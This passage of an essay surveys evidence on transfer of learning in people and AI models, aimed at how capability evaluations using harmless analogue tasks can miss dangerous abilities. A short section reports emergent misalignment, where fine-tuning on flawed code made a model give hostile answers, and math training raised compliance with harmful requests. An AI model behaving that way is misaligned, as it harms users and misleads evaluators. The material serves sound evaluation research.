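Programming lessons teach general ideas, such as how to break a problem into parts, so their benefits might spread further than those of memory exercises. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2018) pooled 105 studies of about 9,000 people, mostly schoolchildren. About half took programming lessons, averaging 25 hours, and the rest were in control groups. The average effect was 0.75 on tests of programming, which the paper counted as near transfer, and 0.47 on all other tests, which it counted as far transfer.

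| Far-transfer test | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Creative thinking | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | 0.57 |
| Monitoring one's own thinking | 0.44 |
| Reasoning | 0.37 |
| Spatial skills | 0.37 |
| Achievement in other school subjects | 0.28 |
| Reading and writing | −0.02 |

These figures are much higher than those for memory training, but about 70 percent of the results came from comparisons with untreated control groups. The far-transfer effect was 0.64 against these groups and only 0.15 against control groups that received some other teaching. The near-transfer figure is also uncertain, since it comes from only 13 studies. Studies that assigned pupils to groups at random found an average near-transfer effect of 0.29, compared with 0.95 for the rest.

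Scherer and colleagues conclude that programming lessons improve other skills, and reject the claim that there is no evidence for this. Their results support that conclusion when the alternative is no extra teaching. For a school choosing between programming and another new course, 0.15 is the more relevant figure.

Some of the transfer classed as far was also fairly near. Many of the studies used Logo, a language in which children write instructions to draw shapes, and several then tested the children on geometry. Scherer and colleagues explain the large effect on creative thinking in a similar way, by listing skills that creative work and programming share. But one could make a similar list for reading and writing, where pupils gained nothing. The effect on creative thinking also falls to 0.52 when a few extreme studies are removed.

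According to Montuori (2024), later research on coding lessons has reported benefits especially for executive functions, the skills people use to plan and control their behavior. Improving these skills would not necessarily help with schoolwork. *School-based language, math, and reading interventions for executive functions* (2026) notes that children with better executive functions tend to do better at school, but that training them seems to have only limited effects on achievement.

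### Arithmetic in markets and classrooms

A few weeks of training may be too little for a skill to transfer to other tasks. *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) studied children in India who regularly did arithmetic while selling goods in markets. Most of them also went to school.

In Kolkata, researchers posing as customers bought unusual quantities of goods from 201 of these children. A customer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees, and pay with a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out that the potatoes cost 16 rupees and the onions 21, add the two, and give 163 rupees in change. In each of three sales, at least 95 percent of the children got the right answer by their second try, mostly without writing anything down. On a standard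 school test, 54 percent of the children could subtract one two-digit number from another, and 32 percent could divide a three-digit number by a single digit.

Banerjee and colleagues repeated the study in Delhi with 400 working children and added 200 schoolchildren of similar age with no selling experience. The schoolchildren sold goods in a pretend market, where they could use pen and paper and had no time limit.

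| Task (Delhi) | Working children correct | Schoolchildren correct |
|---|---|---|
| Three sales, in a real market or a pretend one | 96, 99 and 97 percent | 63, 51 and 69 percent |
| Five imaginary sales, described by the researcher | 76 percent | 96 percent |
| Written subtraction | 51 percent | 76 percent |
| Written division | 15 percent | 56 percent |

In a third study, with new groups of children, the researchers took away the schoolchildren's pen and paper and set a time limit. In the pretend market, 10 percent of the schoolchildren gave the correct change, compared with 85 percent of the working children in real sales. Both groups also heard a story about a boy who takes 200 rupees to the market and buys two vegetables, and had to work out in their heads how much he had left. On the first attempt, 36 percent of the working children and 1 percent of the schoolchildren answered correctly.

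The paper's title overstates the result. Schoolchildren solved 96 percent of the imaginary sales when they had paper and plenty of time, so they could apply school arithmetic to shopping, but their methods were too slow and laborious for a real market. Some turned multiplication into long strings of additions, or drew tally marks and counted them.

The working children's skill also extended somewhat beyond their daily routine. In Delhi, 96 percent could price an imaginary sale of their own goods at the usual price, and 88 percent at a new price. The figure fell to 69 percent with two different goods, and to 61 percent when the goods also came in unfamiliar units. More of the children used pen and paper as the problems became less familiar, from 4 percent for their own goods to 58 percent for sums with no story. Banerjee and colleagues think that abstract problems prompted these children to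 use school methods they had never mastered instead of the mental methods they used well. This resembles the misleading reminders in the analogy experiments, where a problem's appearance led people to the wrong method.

The researchers also tested other explanations. Paying working children for correct answers in the market made no difference, so the pressure of a real sale does not seem to explain their success. Encouraging them or starting with market problems reduced their stress but did not improve their abstract subtraction. Hints to imagine a sum as a purchase or to round the numbers did not help either. Hints helped people far more on the radiation problem, perhaps because they needed to recall only one idea.

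A school test would have been a poor way to find out whether these children could handle a sale. In Delhi, 96 percent managed the first sale, which required subtraction to give change, but only 51 percent passed written subtraction. Even if every child who passed the test also managed the sale, 45 of every 96 children who managed it failed the test, so the share who failed was at least 47 percent. For written division, it was at least 84 percent.

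Nobody assigned children at random to work in markets, so this was not a training experiment. The schoolchildren had also completed about one more grade on average than the sellers. The averages don't show whether the best sellers were the best at written sums, so market and written performance could still be highly correlated within each group. But even a high correlation would not make a pass mark chosen for schoolchildren suitable for the sellers, who had learned arithmetic differently. Evaluators may make the same mistake if they set the pass mark for an analogue task using models that learned the skill from one kind of training data, then apply it to a model that learned from another.

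### Flight simulators

Flight simulators are harmless practice for dangerous work. A student pilot can practice for an engine failure repeatedly without risking a crash. To measure how much flying time this practice saves, the American aviation psychologist Stanley Roscoe used the *transfer effectiveness ratio*:

ratio = (flight hours needed without the simulator − flight hours needed after simulator training) / simulator hours

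Suppose students need 10 flight hours to master a set of maneuvers, but only 7 after 6 hours in a simulator. The ratio is (10 − 7) / 6, or 0.5, so each simulator hour replaces half an hour of flying. If cost is the only concern, the simulator is worthwhile when an hour in it costs less than half as much as an hour in the air. The text-editor experiments used percentage savings, which would be 30 percent here, but that measure leaves out the time spent in the simulator.

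Roscoe also pointed out that each additional hour in the simulator tends to save less flying time. If another 6 hours in the simulator reduced the flying time only from 7 hours to 6, the overall ratio would fall to 4 / 12, or 0.33. The ratio for the additional hours alone would be 1 / 6, or about 0.17. The ratio therefore depends on the amount of practice as well as the simulator.

Designers have often tried to increase transfer by making simulators more realistic, but not all gains in realism, or *fidelity*, help students learn. Robert Hays and colleagues concluded in a 1992 meta-analysis that jet pilots learned better from simulators and aircraft together than from aircraft alone, but that physical motion in the simulators added little. Even a device that looks nothing like a cockpit can help. In 1994 Daniel Gopher and colleagues reported that Israeli Air Force cadets who had spent ten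 hours on a computer game called *Space Fortress* did better in later test flights than similar cadets who had not. They chose the game because, like flying, it requires a person to divide attention among several demanding tasks. However, the comparison group played no game at all, so the trial had the same weakness as a brain-training trial with an inactive control.

A training task only needs to give the student practice at something the real task requires, because the student can learn the rest in the aircraft. A test that replaces a flight needs to include everything that could make the pilot fail, because no later training will cover what it leaves out. No airline would accept a high score on *Space Fortress* as proof that someone can land a plane. Airlines do test pilots in simulators that closely reproduce the cockpit and the aircraft's responses, especially for emergencies too dangerous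 to stage in the air.

An inability argument also needs to rule out misses, which extra realism may not prevent. A capable pilot could fail a simulator test because one control responds differently from the real one, even if the scenery is perfect. The transfer effectiveness ratio does not measure such errors. A simulator with a ratio of 0.5 may save many flight hours and still fail pilots who could fly safely, or pass some who could not.

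### Tests that leave no time to learn

Simulator studies measure how much faster people learn to fly. Most brain-training trials instead give people a new test once, with no feedback or chance to learn. In 1999 John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz objected that earlier learning prepares people to learn something new, a major benefit that such tests can miss. Thorndike and Woodworth had acknowledged the same possibility a century earlier.

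*Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* (Schwartz, Bransford and Sears, 2005) describes an experiment by Kay Burgess, who asked fifth-graders and college students to plan how their state could increase its population of bald eagles. Neither group had studied the subject, and both produced unworkable plans. When Burgess then asked what they would like to know, the fifth-graders asked what eagles eat and how big they are, while the college students asked what kinds of ecosystem eagles need and what had caused their decline. The college students' education had taught them to ask better questions, although Burgess did not test whether they would learn faster.

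Schwartz and Taylor Martin tested this in 2004 with 15 classes of ninth-graders. The students had to compare results on different scales, for example to decide whether a high jumper or a javelin thrower had broken a world record by the more impressive margin. Some tried to invent their own method, and nobody found one that worked in general. Others learned a working method from the teacher and practiced it. Later, everyone took a test that ended with a new problem of this kind. In half the copies, an earlier question included a worked example of a method that would solve the final problem.

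Without the worked example, the two groups did about equally badly on the final problem. Students who had tried to invent a method and then received the example succeeded about twice as often as any other group. The example made no difference to students who had learned the teacher's method, although nearly all of them had followed the example's steps correctly. A test without the example would have shown no benefit from trying to invent a method.

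In 1993 the psychologist Douglas Detterman defended a stricter standard. He defined transfer as the degree to which people repeat a behavior in a new situation, and argued that studies claiming to find it usually relied on very generous criteria. A test that includes a lesson does measure learning as well as transfer, as this standard implies, but that doesn't explain Schwartz and Martin's result, because both groups received the same example and only one benefited. *Transfer of Learning*, Jose Mestre's report on a 2002 workshop, gives Bransford and Schwartz's view that one-shot tests work well for established expertise but are often not sensitive enough to detect what beginners have gained.

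The objection does not support the claims made for brain training, because sellers of these programs promise better reasoning and memory, which should show up on an ordinary test. If they claimed instead that training helps people learn new subjects faster, they would need trials that measured the speed of learning.

The objection is more serious for AI testing because someone misusing a model could give it manuals and worked examples, report what went wrong and ask it to try again. An evaluator who allows one attempt at an unfamiliar analogue task may therefore miss a model that would succeed with this help. A fairer test would include such material and several rounds of feedback. Evaluators could also adapt Schwartz and Martin's design by giving the worked example in only half the runs. If scores are much higher with the example, failure without it is weak evidence of inability. If they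 aren't higher, the model may still be capable, since the students who had practiced the teacher's method didn't benefit from the example either.

Adding lessons to the test can raise the false alarm rate, because an example that explains too much may let a model pass the analogue without being able to do the target task. The test should therefore include only help that a real user could also provide for the target task.

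## What models carry over from training on one task to another

AI researchers can copy a model, train each copy on a different subject and compare the copies with the original. This avoids much of what makes brain-training trials hard to interpret, such as participants learning elsewhere during the trial or improving because they expect to.

### How models learn

In *pretraining*, a language model predicts the next word or piece of a word across an enormous amount of text, and training slightly adjusts its numerical weights after each error. *Fine-tuning* continues training on a smaller, selected set of material. In *supervised* fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked answers written by a person or another model. In *reinforcement learning*, it writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

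A model can also learn from documents or examples in its prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this leaves the weights unchanged. The model therefore keeps nothing it learned this way once the text is removed from the prompt.

### New rules for a practiced task

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested near transfer by changing one rule of a task that a model had practiced. In one task, a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was following directions through city streets. The model practiced with compass directions and then had to answer with "left" and "right". The prompt always stated the current rule.

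They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images. The table gives its scores under the new rule, in percent.

| Task | Before this training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, shown in images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, shown in images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

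Reinforcement learning helped in all four cases, though only slightly in the card game, while supervised training hurt in all of them. The 1.3 percent score on navigation is lower than picking turns at random would give, so the model probably kept giving compass directions. If so, it could still navigate, and a test that changed only the names of the moves would have missed that ability.

### From mathematics to other subjects

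Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, looked for transfer between less similar tasks. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics alone and tested them on other subjects. Scores are in percent.

| Test | Before | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
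| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Health-care exam questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both copies improved greatly at mathematics. The copy trained with reinforcement learning also improved on all five other tests here, while the copy trained with supervised learning got worse on three of them. Huan and colleagues saw a similar difference among more than 20 existing models.

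They summarize such results in a transferability index. For each test, they divide the gain by the starting score, then divide the average for the other reasoning tests by the average for mathematics. The reinforcement copy's index was about 80 percent, which suggests that most of the benefit carried over, but it would be about 15 percent without the planning test, where the score rose by five times its low starting value.

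Two studies from 2026 suggest that the supervised copies did badly because of how researchers had trained them. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the weak transfer by training Qwen3-14B on 20,000 worked mathematics problems in a single pass. They then trained it on the same problems for eight passes. Several scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and ended higher than they started. Science rose from 44 to 63 percent, programming from 38 to 55, and following instructions from 64 to 69.

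The quality of the worked answers also mattered. When Ren and colleagues used the same problems with short human-written solutions, some of which skipped steps, the programming score fell to 20 percent. Very aggressive training also eventually reduced transfer. Taatgen's model of human skill likewise predicts that skills become more specific to their task with long practice, but in these experiments most of the benefit outside mathematics came late in training.

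In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pointed to a difference in the amount of data. In a typical comparison, the reinforcement copy learns from eight attempts at each problem and the supervised copy from one correct answer. Hou and colleagues increased the supervised set from about 15,000 answers to 138,000, including many wrong ones, to match what the reinforcement copy had seen. Outside mathematics, the supervised copy of Qwen2.5-7B then did about as well as the reinforcement copy, and it did better with the best mixture of sources. However, 90 percent of that mixture came from a copy that had already been through reinforcement learning. Supervised training can evidently pass on what reinforcement learning has found, but this experiment doesn't show that supervised training could replace reinforcement learning.

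### A number game that raised science scores

One of Ren and colleagues' training sets consisted of 20,000 rounds of Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, using only simple arithmetic. After this training, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 44 to 53 percent on graduate-level science and from 38 to 44 percent on programming.

The smaller model seems to have picked up habits from the Countdown answers, which came from a larger model that wrote out long attempts, checked them, and backed up when it got stuck. This may explain why the transfer looks like formal discipline, which brain-training trials on people did not support. When Ren and colleagues removed the exploratory reasoning from the ordinary mathematics answers and left only the final solutions, the score on competition problems was 17 percent instead of 66.

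The habits helped only models that already had enough knowledge to use them. InternLM2.5-20B, a weaker model despite its larger size, gained less than one point on a standard mathematics test after training on Countdown. A very small Qwen3 model trained on the full mathematics set wrote longer answers but didn't get much better at anything.

Countdown contains no science, so the model must already have had the knowledge behind its extra correct answers, and its first score understated what it could do. An evaluator might therefore train a model on harmless reasoning problems, as a form of elicitation, before giving it an analogue task. But scores can dip before they recover, so a brief round of training could hide ability.

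### Learning how to answer

Some apparent transfer is only the model learning to put its answers in a format the grading program can read. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model that was trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements and then tested on ordinary mathematics problems. Its score rose from 13 to 55 percent after supervised training and to 65 percent after reinforcement learning. The original model scored low largely because it did not use the required answer format, which the supervised stage taught, so the ten-point gain from reinforcement learning is better evidence of transfer than the 42-point gain before it.

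The same problem can look like a loss of knowledge. One of the supervised copies in Hou and colleagues scored 1.1 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with up to ten options per question. A model that knew nothing would get about 10 percent by guessing, so this copy must often have failed to give a readable answer. A score well below the guessing rate is a sign that something is wrong with the test or the format, and it should never count as evidence of inability.

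### Which subjects gain from which

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on each of four subjects, with 5,000 problems per subject. The logic problems were "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some people always lie and the rest always tell the truth. The table shows gains in percentage points.

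| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Other puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Other puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Logic training raised mathematics scores 94 percent as much as mathematics training did, but mathematics training raised logic scores only 12 percent as much as logic training did. If mathematics were the hazardous skill and knights-and-knaves logic puzzles the harmless stand-in, mathematics training could raise a model's score on the hazardous skill from 41 to 66 percent while its score on the stand-in rose only from 21 to 30 percent.

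Yang and colleagues suspect that mathematics scores improve so easily because the model already saw a lot of mathematics in pretraining, so almost any further training brings out the ability. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) supports this explanation. Reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring the responses, raised mathematics and programming scores nearly as much as training on mathematics did.

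The science figures are less reliable. All the copies started at around 10 percent on a test with four options per question, and the one trained on mathematics ended at 20 percent, still below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

The pattern of transfer also varies between studies. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers mathematics, programming, database queries and general reasoning, and finds improvement in nine of the 12 pairs of different subjects. Mathematics was the most useful subject to train on but improved least from training on other subjects, the reverse of what Yang and colleagues found. The 2026 paper's figures are guaranteed minimum accuracies rather than test scores, which may explain part of the difference. An evaluator can't assume that transfer between two subjects in one study will be the same for another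 model.

### Broad changes in behavior

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated subjects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, and the model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Ren and colleagues found a related effect from harmless training. Their models complied with harmful requests more often after learning from long mathematics solutions. The trained model wrote excuses such as "for educational purposes" in 67 percent of its responses to such requests, compared with 6 percent before training. Neither result means that the models gained a new skill. A model that stops refusing may reveal an ability it already had, so refusals are not evidence that a model is unable to do a task.

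### People and models learning the same thing

Few experiments give people and models the same material to learn. One is *Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which used a virtual room with seven levers and a locked door. To open the door, the player must move two levers in the right order. Each room has three solutions, and the player has 30 attempts to find them all. In some rooms the three solutions share the same first lever, and in the rest they share the same second lever. A later room keeps this structure but changes the levers' positions and colors.

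The figures for people come from a 2018 study by Mark Edmonds and colleagues. The table shows the average number of attempts, with and without experience of an earlier room of the same type.

| | Without an earlier room | With an earlier room |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 |

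Only the people and Gemini improved by more than chance could easily explain. People found their first solution in 5 attempts instead of 9, but no model found its first solution reliably faster. Gemini and DeepSeek were faster only at finding their second solution, for which Gemini's average fell from 3.3 attempts to 1.1. Xiang and colleagues conclude that people carry an abstract plan into a new room, whereas models must first match the plan to the levers in front of them.

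The comparison favors people in one respect, because they had worked through earlier rooms themselves, while the models only read a list of the solutions. Some of the people's advantage on the first solution may come from practice with the task. Even without help, Gemini needed fewer attempts than people did with help. A model can be very good at a task and still gain little from a related one, so a small training effect doesn't show how capable it is.

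Whether a room was presented in text or pictures made a larger difference than the earlier room did. In rooms where one lever had to be used first, GPT-5.2 found all three solutions every time from text, but only 39 percent of the time from pictures.

Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, compared people with models whose weights changed during learning. Both trained on an invented chess ranking of five famous Americans, including Einstein and Elvis Presley. They judged whether statements about neighbors in the ranking were true or false, and each pair of names always appeared in the same order. The test reversed the names or compared celebrities further apart in the ranking.

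Of 72 people, 54 learned the original statements well enough to continue. They judged 86 to 90 percent of the test statements correctly, depending on whether the ranking placed Einstein above Presley, as most people would expect. Three open models from 2023 and 2024 learned every original statement through fine-tuning but got only 73 to 79 percent of the test right, and they did no better than guessing on reversed statements. The figures for people exclude the quarter who failed to learn the original statements well enough, so they don't describe people in general.

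The best participants had turned the separate statements into one ranked list without being told to. They were about ten percentage points more accurate than the others and usually faster. Llama 3.1 70B had not made such a list during fine-tuning, but it answered almost perfectly when Han and McClelland put one in its prompt.

Earlier work on much smaller networks found a similar gap. In *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022) taught people and networks where to place nine colored shapes on a screen, then tested them on 16 new combinations of the same colors and shapes. In one condition, 47 people, about three quarters of the group, worked out the pattern, but none of the 63 standard networks did. Networks that also switched off some connections for each input behaved much more like people, so the gap depends on the network's design.

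### The same facts in a prompt and in the weights

A model that learns "A is B's mother" through fine-tuning often cannot answer "Who is A's child?" Researchers call this the *reversal curse*. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested it with invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of an invented film. Gemini 1.5 Flash was given each name before its description, and then had to pick the right name for a description. Its accuracy was near zero after fine-tuning but nearly perfect with the whole data set in the prompt.

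The likely reason is that training changes the weights only as far as the training text requires. To predict a sentence that begins with Daphne Barrington's name, the network must make the film more likely after the name, but it doesn't have to make the name more likely after the film. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model has both the name and the film, and can apply a general skill of answering questions about a text. Production rules in people also work in one direction, which is why practice at reading code helped so little with writing it.

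Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, describe the difference using an old experiment on rats. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but ran straight to them once they were hungry or thirsty, so they had learned the locations before they needed them. Lampinen and colleagues argue that networks seldom do this through training alone. When they gave a model a retrieval system that always placed the relevant earlier experience in its prompt, the model handled many of the cases it had previously failed.

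Fine-tuning doesn't always fail in this way. When the invented facts belonged to a larger system of categories, Gemini got some reversals right, perhaps because it could also work out the answer from other facts. Having a model write out the implications of its training documents and adding these to the training set removed much of the gap. Some inferences, such as working out the properties of a category from a single fact about it, remained hard even with the documents in the prompt.

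Longer reasoning seems to solve only part of the problem. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) finds that a model trained to propose names and check each one against its memory got more reversals right, but still fewer than a model with the facts in its prompt. According to *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), models can recover some reversals if they are trained to fill in words hidden throughout a sentence. This fits the explanation above, since such training requires predictions in both directions.

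An analogue task that asks for knowledge from an unusual direction can therefore miss what a model knows.

### Looking for identical elements inside a network

Thorndike defined identical elements in terms of brain cells, which he could not observe. Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network and check whether two tasks use the same parts.

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, tested transfer in very small networks and 305 people. Participants learned where six plants grow on a circular planet in summer and in winter. The angle between the summer and winter positions was the same for every plant. They then learned six new plants for which this angle was the same as before or differed by 30 or 180 degrees.

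People and networks both did better at first on the new plants when the new angle was closer to the old one. When they returned to the first plants, those who had learned the 30-degree variation were more likely to apply the new angle by mistake. The networks stored similar tasks in overlapping patterns of activity and very different tasks in separate ones. The overlap therefore helped them learn the new task but made them worse at the old one. Some people avoided this damage, but they also carried over less from the first task to the second.

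Something similar may happen in language models. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38 to 25 percent. So a model that has recently specialized might do worse on a neighboring analogue task.

Large models also use some of the same parts in very different settings. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced *features*, patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same features for smallness and oppositeness were active, along with others specific to each language. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active in plain sums and also when the model worked out a journal article's year from its volume number, a task that doesn't look like arithmetic on the surface.

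In 2024, Laura Ruis and colleagues estimated how strongly each of five million pretraining documents had influenced the answers of two language models. For factual questions, the influential documents differed from one question to the next and often contained the answer. For simple mathematics problems, the same documents tended to influence the answers to many problems of one type. These documents usually showed how to carry out the method, in words or code, and seldom contained the answer.

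The estimates are approximate and come from problems as easy as finding the slope of a line, but they suggest that procedures carry over more readily than facts. If so, an analogue task that keeps a hazardous task's procedure and replaces its facts would test the part most likely to carry over. It would provide little evidence about whether the model knows the facts that the hazardous task requires.

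Shared parts let us predict that damaging or improving a part will affect every task that depends on it. But they are a poor guide to whether a model will succeed. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick showed this in a 2024 paper on GPT-2 Medium, an early language model. They compared completing a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with naming the color of one object in a list.

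The model used largely the same *attention heads* (components that move information between words) for both tasks, with about 78 percent overlap. It did the first task well but got only 49.6 percent of the color questions right. A few heads that rule out wrong answers in the first task did not do so in the second. When the researchers made four heads act as they did in the first task, accuracy on the color questions rose to 93.7 percent.

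## How scores correlate across tasks, in people and in models

Correlations between task scores are more relevant to AI testing than training studies are, because an evaluator wants to predict one score from another. A correlation, written *r*, ranges from −1 to 1. An *r* of 1 means that scores on one task exactly determine scores on the other, and an *r* of 0 means that knowing the first set of scores doesn't help predict the second.

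### The general factor in people

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that scores on all such tests depend partly on one general ability, which he called *g*, and partly on abilities specific to each test.

A test's *loading* is its correlation with *g*. If two tests have only *g* in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. Suppose vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, number puzzles 0.7 and picturing rotated shapes 0.6. Vocabulary correlates with number puzzles at 0.56 and with rotation at 0.48, while number puzzles and rotation correlate at 0.42. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that *g* accounts for, which is 64 percent for vocabulary, 49 percent for number puzzles and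 36 percent for rotation. *Factor analysis* estimates the loadings from the correlations.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that a single dimension, *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in human test scores. Estimates of *g* from different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, so the choice of tests hardly matters as long as they are varied.

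Psychologists still disagree about whether *g* is a real ability or only a useful summary. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has thousands of small, unrelated processes, and each test depends on a random 60 percent of them. Any two tests will then share many processes, and their scores will correlate at about 0.6. Thomson's shared processes are close to Thorndike's identical elements. A more recent theory holds that growth in one ability promotes growth in others during childhood, so abilities become correlated even if they began separately. The correlations alone don't show which explanation is right.

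### Correlation without training transfer

Working memory and reasoning are among the most closely related abilities. In 2005 Michael Kane, David Hambrick and Andrew Conway reanalyzed data from more than 3,000 people and found a median correlation of 0.72 between the two, after allowing for measurement error. The same year, Phillip Ackerman and colleagues estimated a lower correlation, 0.48, between working memory and general ability.

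Yet people who train their working memory hardly improve at reasoning. If better memory directly improved reasoning, and 0.72 measured the strength of the effect, a gain of 0.24 standard deviations on memory tests should raise reasoning scores by about 0.17. In the trials that Sala and colleagues pooled, scores on less closely related tests rose by about 0.03.

A common cause can explain both findings. In a primary school, taller children usually read better, because older children are taller and have also had more lessons. Height predicts reading quite well across the whole school, but a child who puts on thick-soled shoes does not become a better reader. The same reasoning applies to memory, with *G* for whatever the two abilities have in common:

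memory score = *aG* + *M*

reasoning score = *bG* + *R*

*M* and *R* are the parts specific to each test, and they are unrelated to *G* and to each other. If *G* and the two scores each have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between the scores is *a* × *b*. When *a* and *b* are both 0.85, the correlation is 0.72. Exercises that improve only *M*, such as teaching people a trick for grouping digits, raise the memory score but don't change the reasoning score.

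Because of the common cause, a memory test gives a fair indication of how well an untrained person reasons, even though practice at one does not improve the other. The prediction is too high for a person who has practiced the memory test, because practice raised their score without improving their reasoning. An evaluator who relies on a correlation therefore has to know whether the system under test got its score in the same way as the systems that showed the correlation.

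### Work samples and job performance

Employers face a problem much like the evaluator's, since they have to predict how well someone will do a job from a shorter test. A *work sample* is a test in which the applicant does part of the job, such as welding a joint or fixing a bug. Its *validity* is the correlation between test scores and later job performance, which researchers usually measure with supervisors' ratings.

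In a 1998 review, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the validity of work samples at 0.54, the highest of any selection method they considered. In 2005, Philip Roth, Philip Bobko and Lynn McFarland collected more studies and found an average of 0.26, or 0.33 after correcting for inconsistent ratings. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues also arrived at 0.33 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, and lowered the estimate for general cognitive tests by a similar amount, from 0.51 to 0.31.

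Much of their revision concerns how to correct for applicants who were not hired. Employers can measure job performance only among the people they hired. If they hired by test score, the data leave out low scorers, and the correlation between scores and performance is lower than it would be among all applicants. Earlier reviewers had raised their estimates to compensate. Sackett and colleagues argued that these corrections were often too large, because many studies tested existing employees who had not been selected using that test.

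A correlation can be turned into a miss rate if we make some assumptions. Suppose that both sets of scores follow bell curves, that half the applicants are capable of the job, and that half pass the test. Then

miss rate = 1/2 − arcsin(*r*) / π.

The test fails 32 percent of capable applicants when *r* is 0.54 and 39 percent when *r* is 0.33. A coin toss would fail 50 percent of them.

Work samples probably measure ability better than these figures imply, because supervisors' ratings also reflect effort, cooperation and the supervisors' own opinions. An evaluator of dangerous abilities instead wants to know what a model can do at its best. But realism alone doesn't guarantee accurate prediction. Sackett and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.40 for written tests of job knowledge, slightly higher than for work samples.

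### A general factor in AI benchmarks

Researchers have applied factor analysis to AI models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a mental test. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did this with 591 models and found an average correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. Later studies used newer models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) used published scores for 156 models. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard and counted the same model at different levels of reasoning effort as separate entries.

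| Study | Models or settings | Benchmarks | Variation along the main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66 percent |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75 percent |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79 percent |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90 percent |

The studies used different statistical methods, so their percentages are only roughly comparable, but all are above the usual human range. The research group Epoch AI found that the correlation between two benchmarks depends little on whether they cover the same subject. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

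A set of tests can be less varied than its labels suggest. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports that scores on the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, which range from economics to physics, correlate at 0.95 on average. Testing a model on more subjects in the same format therefore adds little information about how it ranks against other models. An evaluator who gives a model several such tests and counts each failure as independent evidence will be too confident that the model lacks the ability.

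One dimension doesn't capture everything, however. In Sha and Zhao's data, the model with the best average over six benchmarks ranked 441st out of 4,576 in mathematics. Researchers disagree about how many smaller dimensions there are, and the number they find depends on which models, benchmarks and statistical rules they use. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes these factors as comprehension, language modeling and reasoning.

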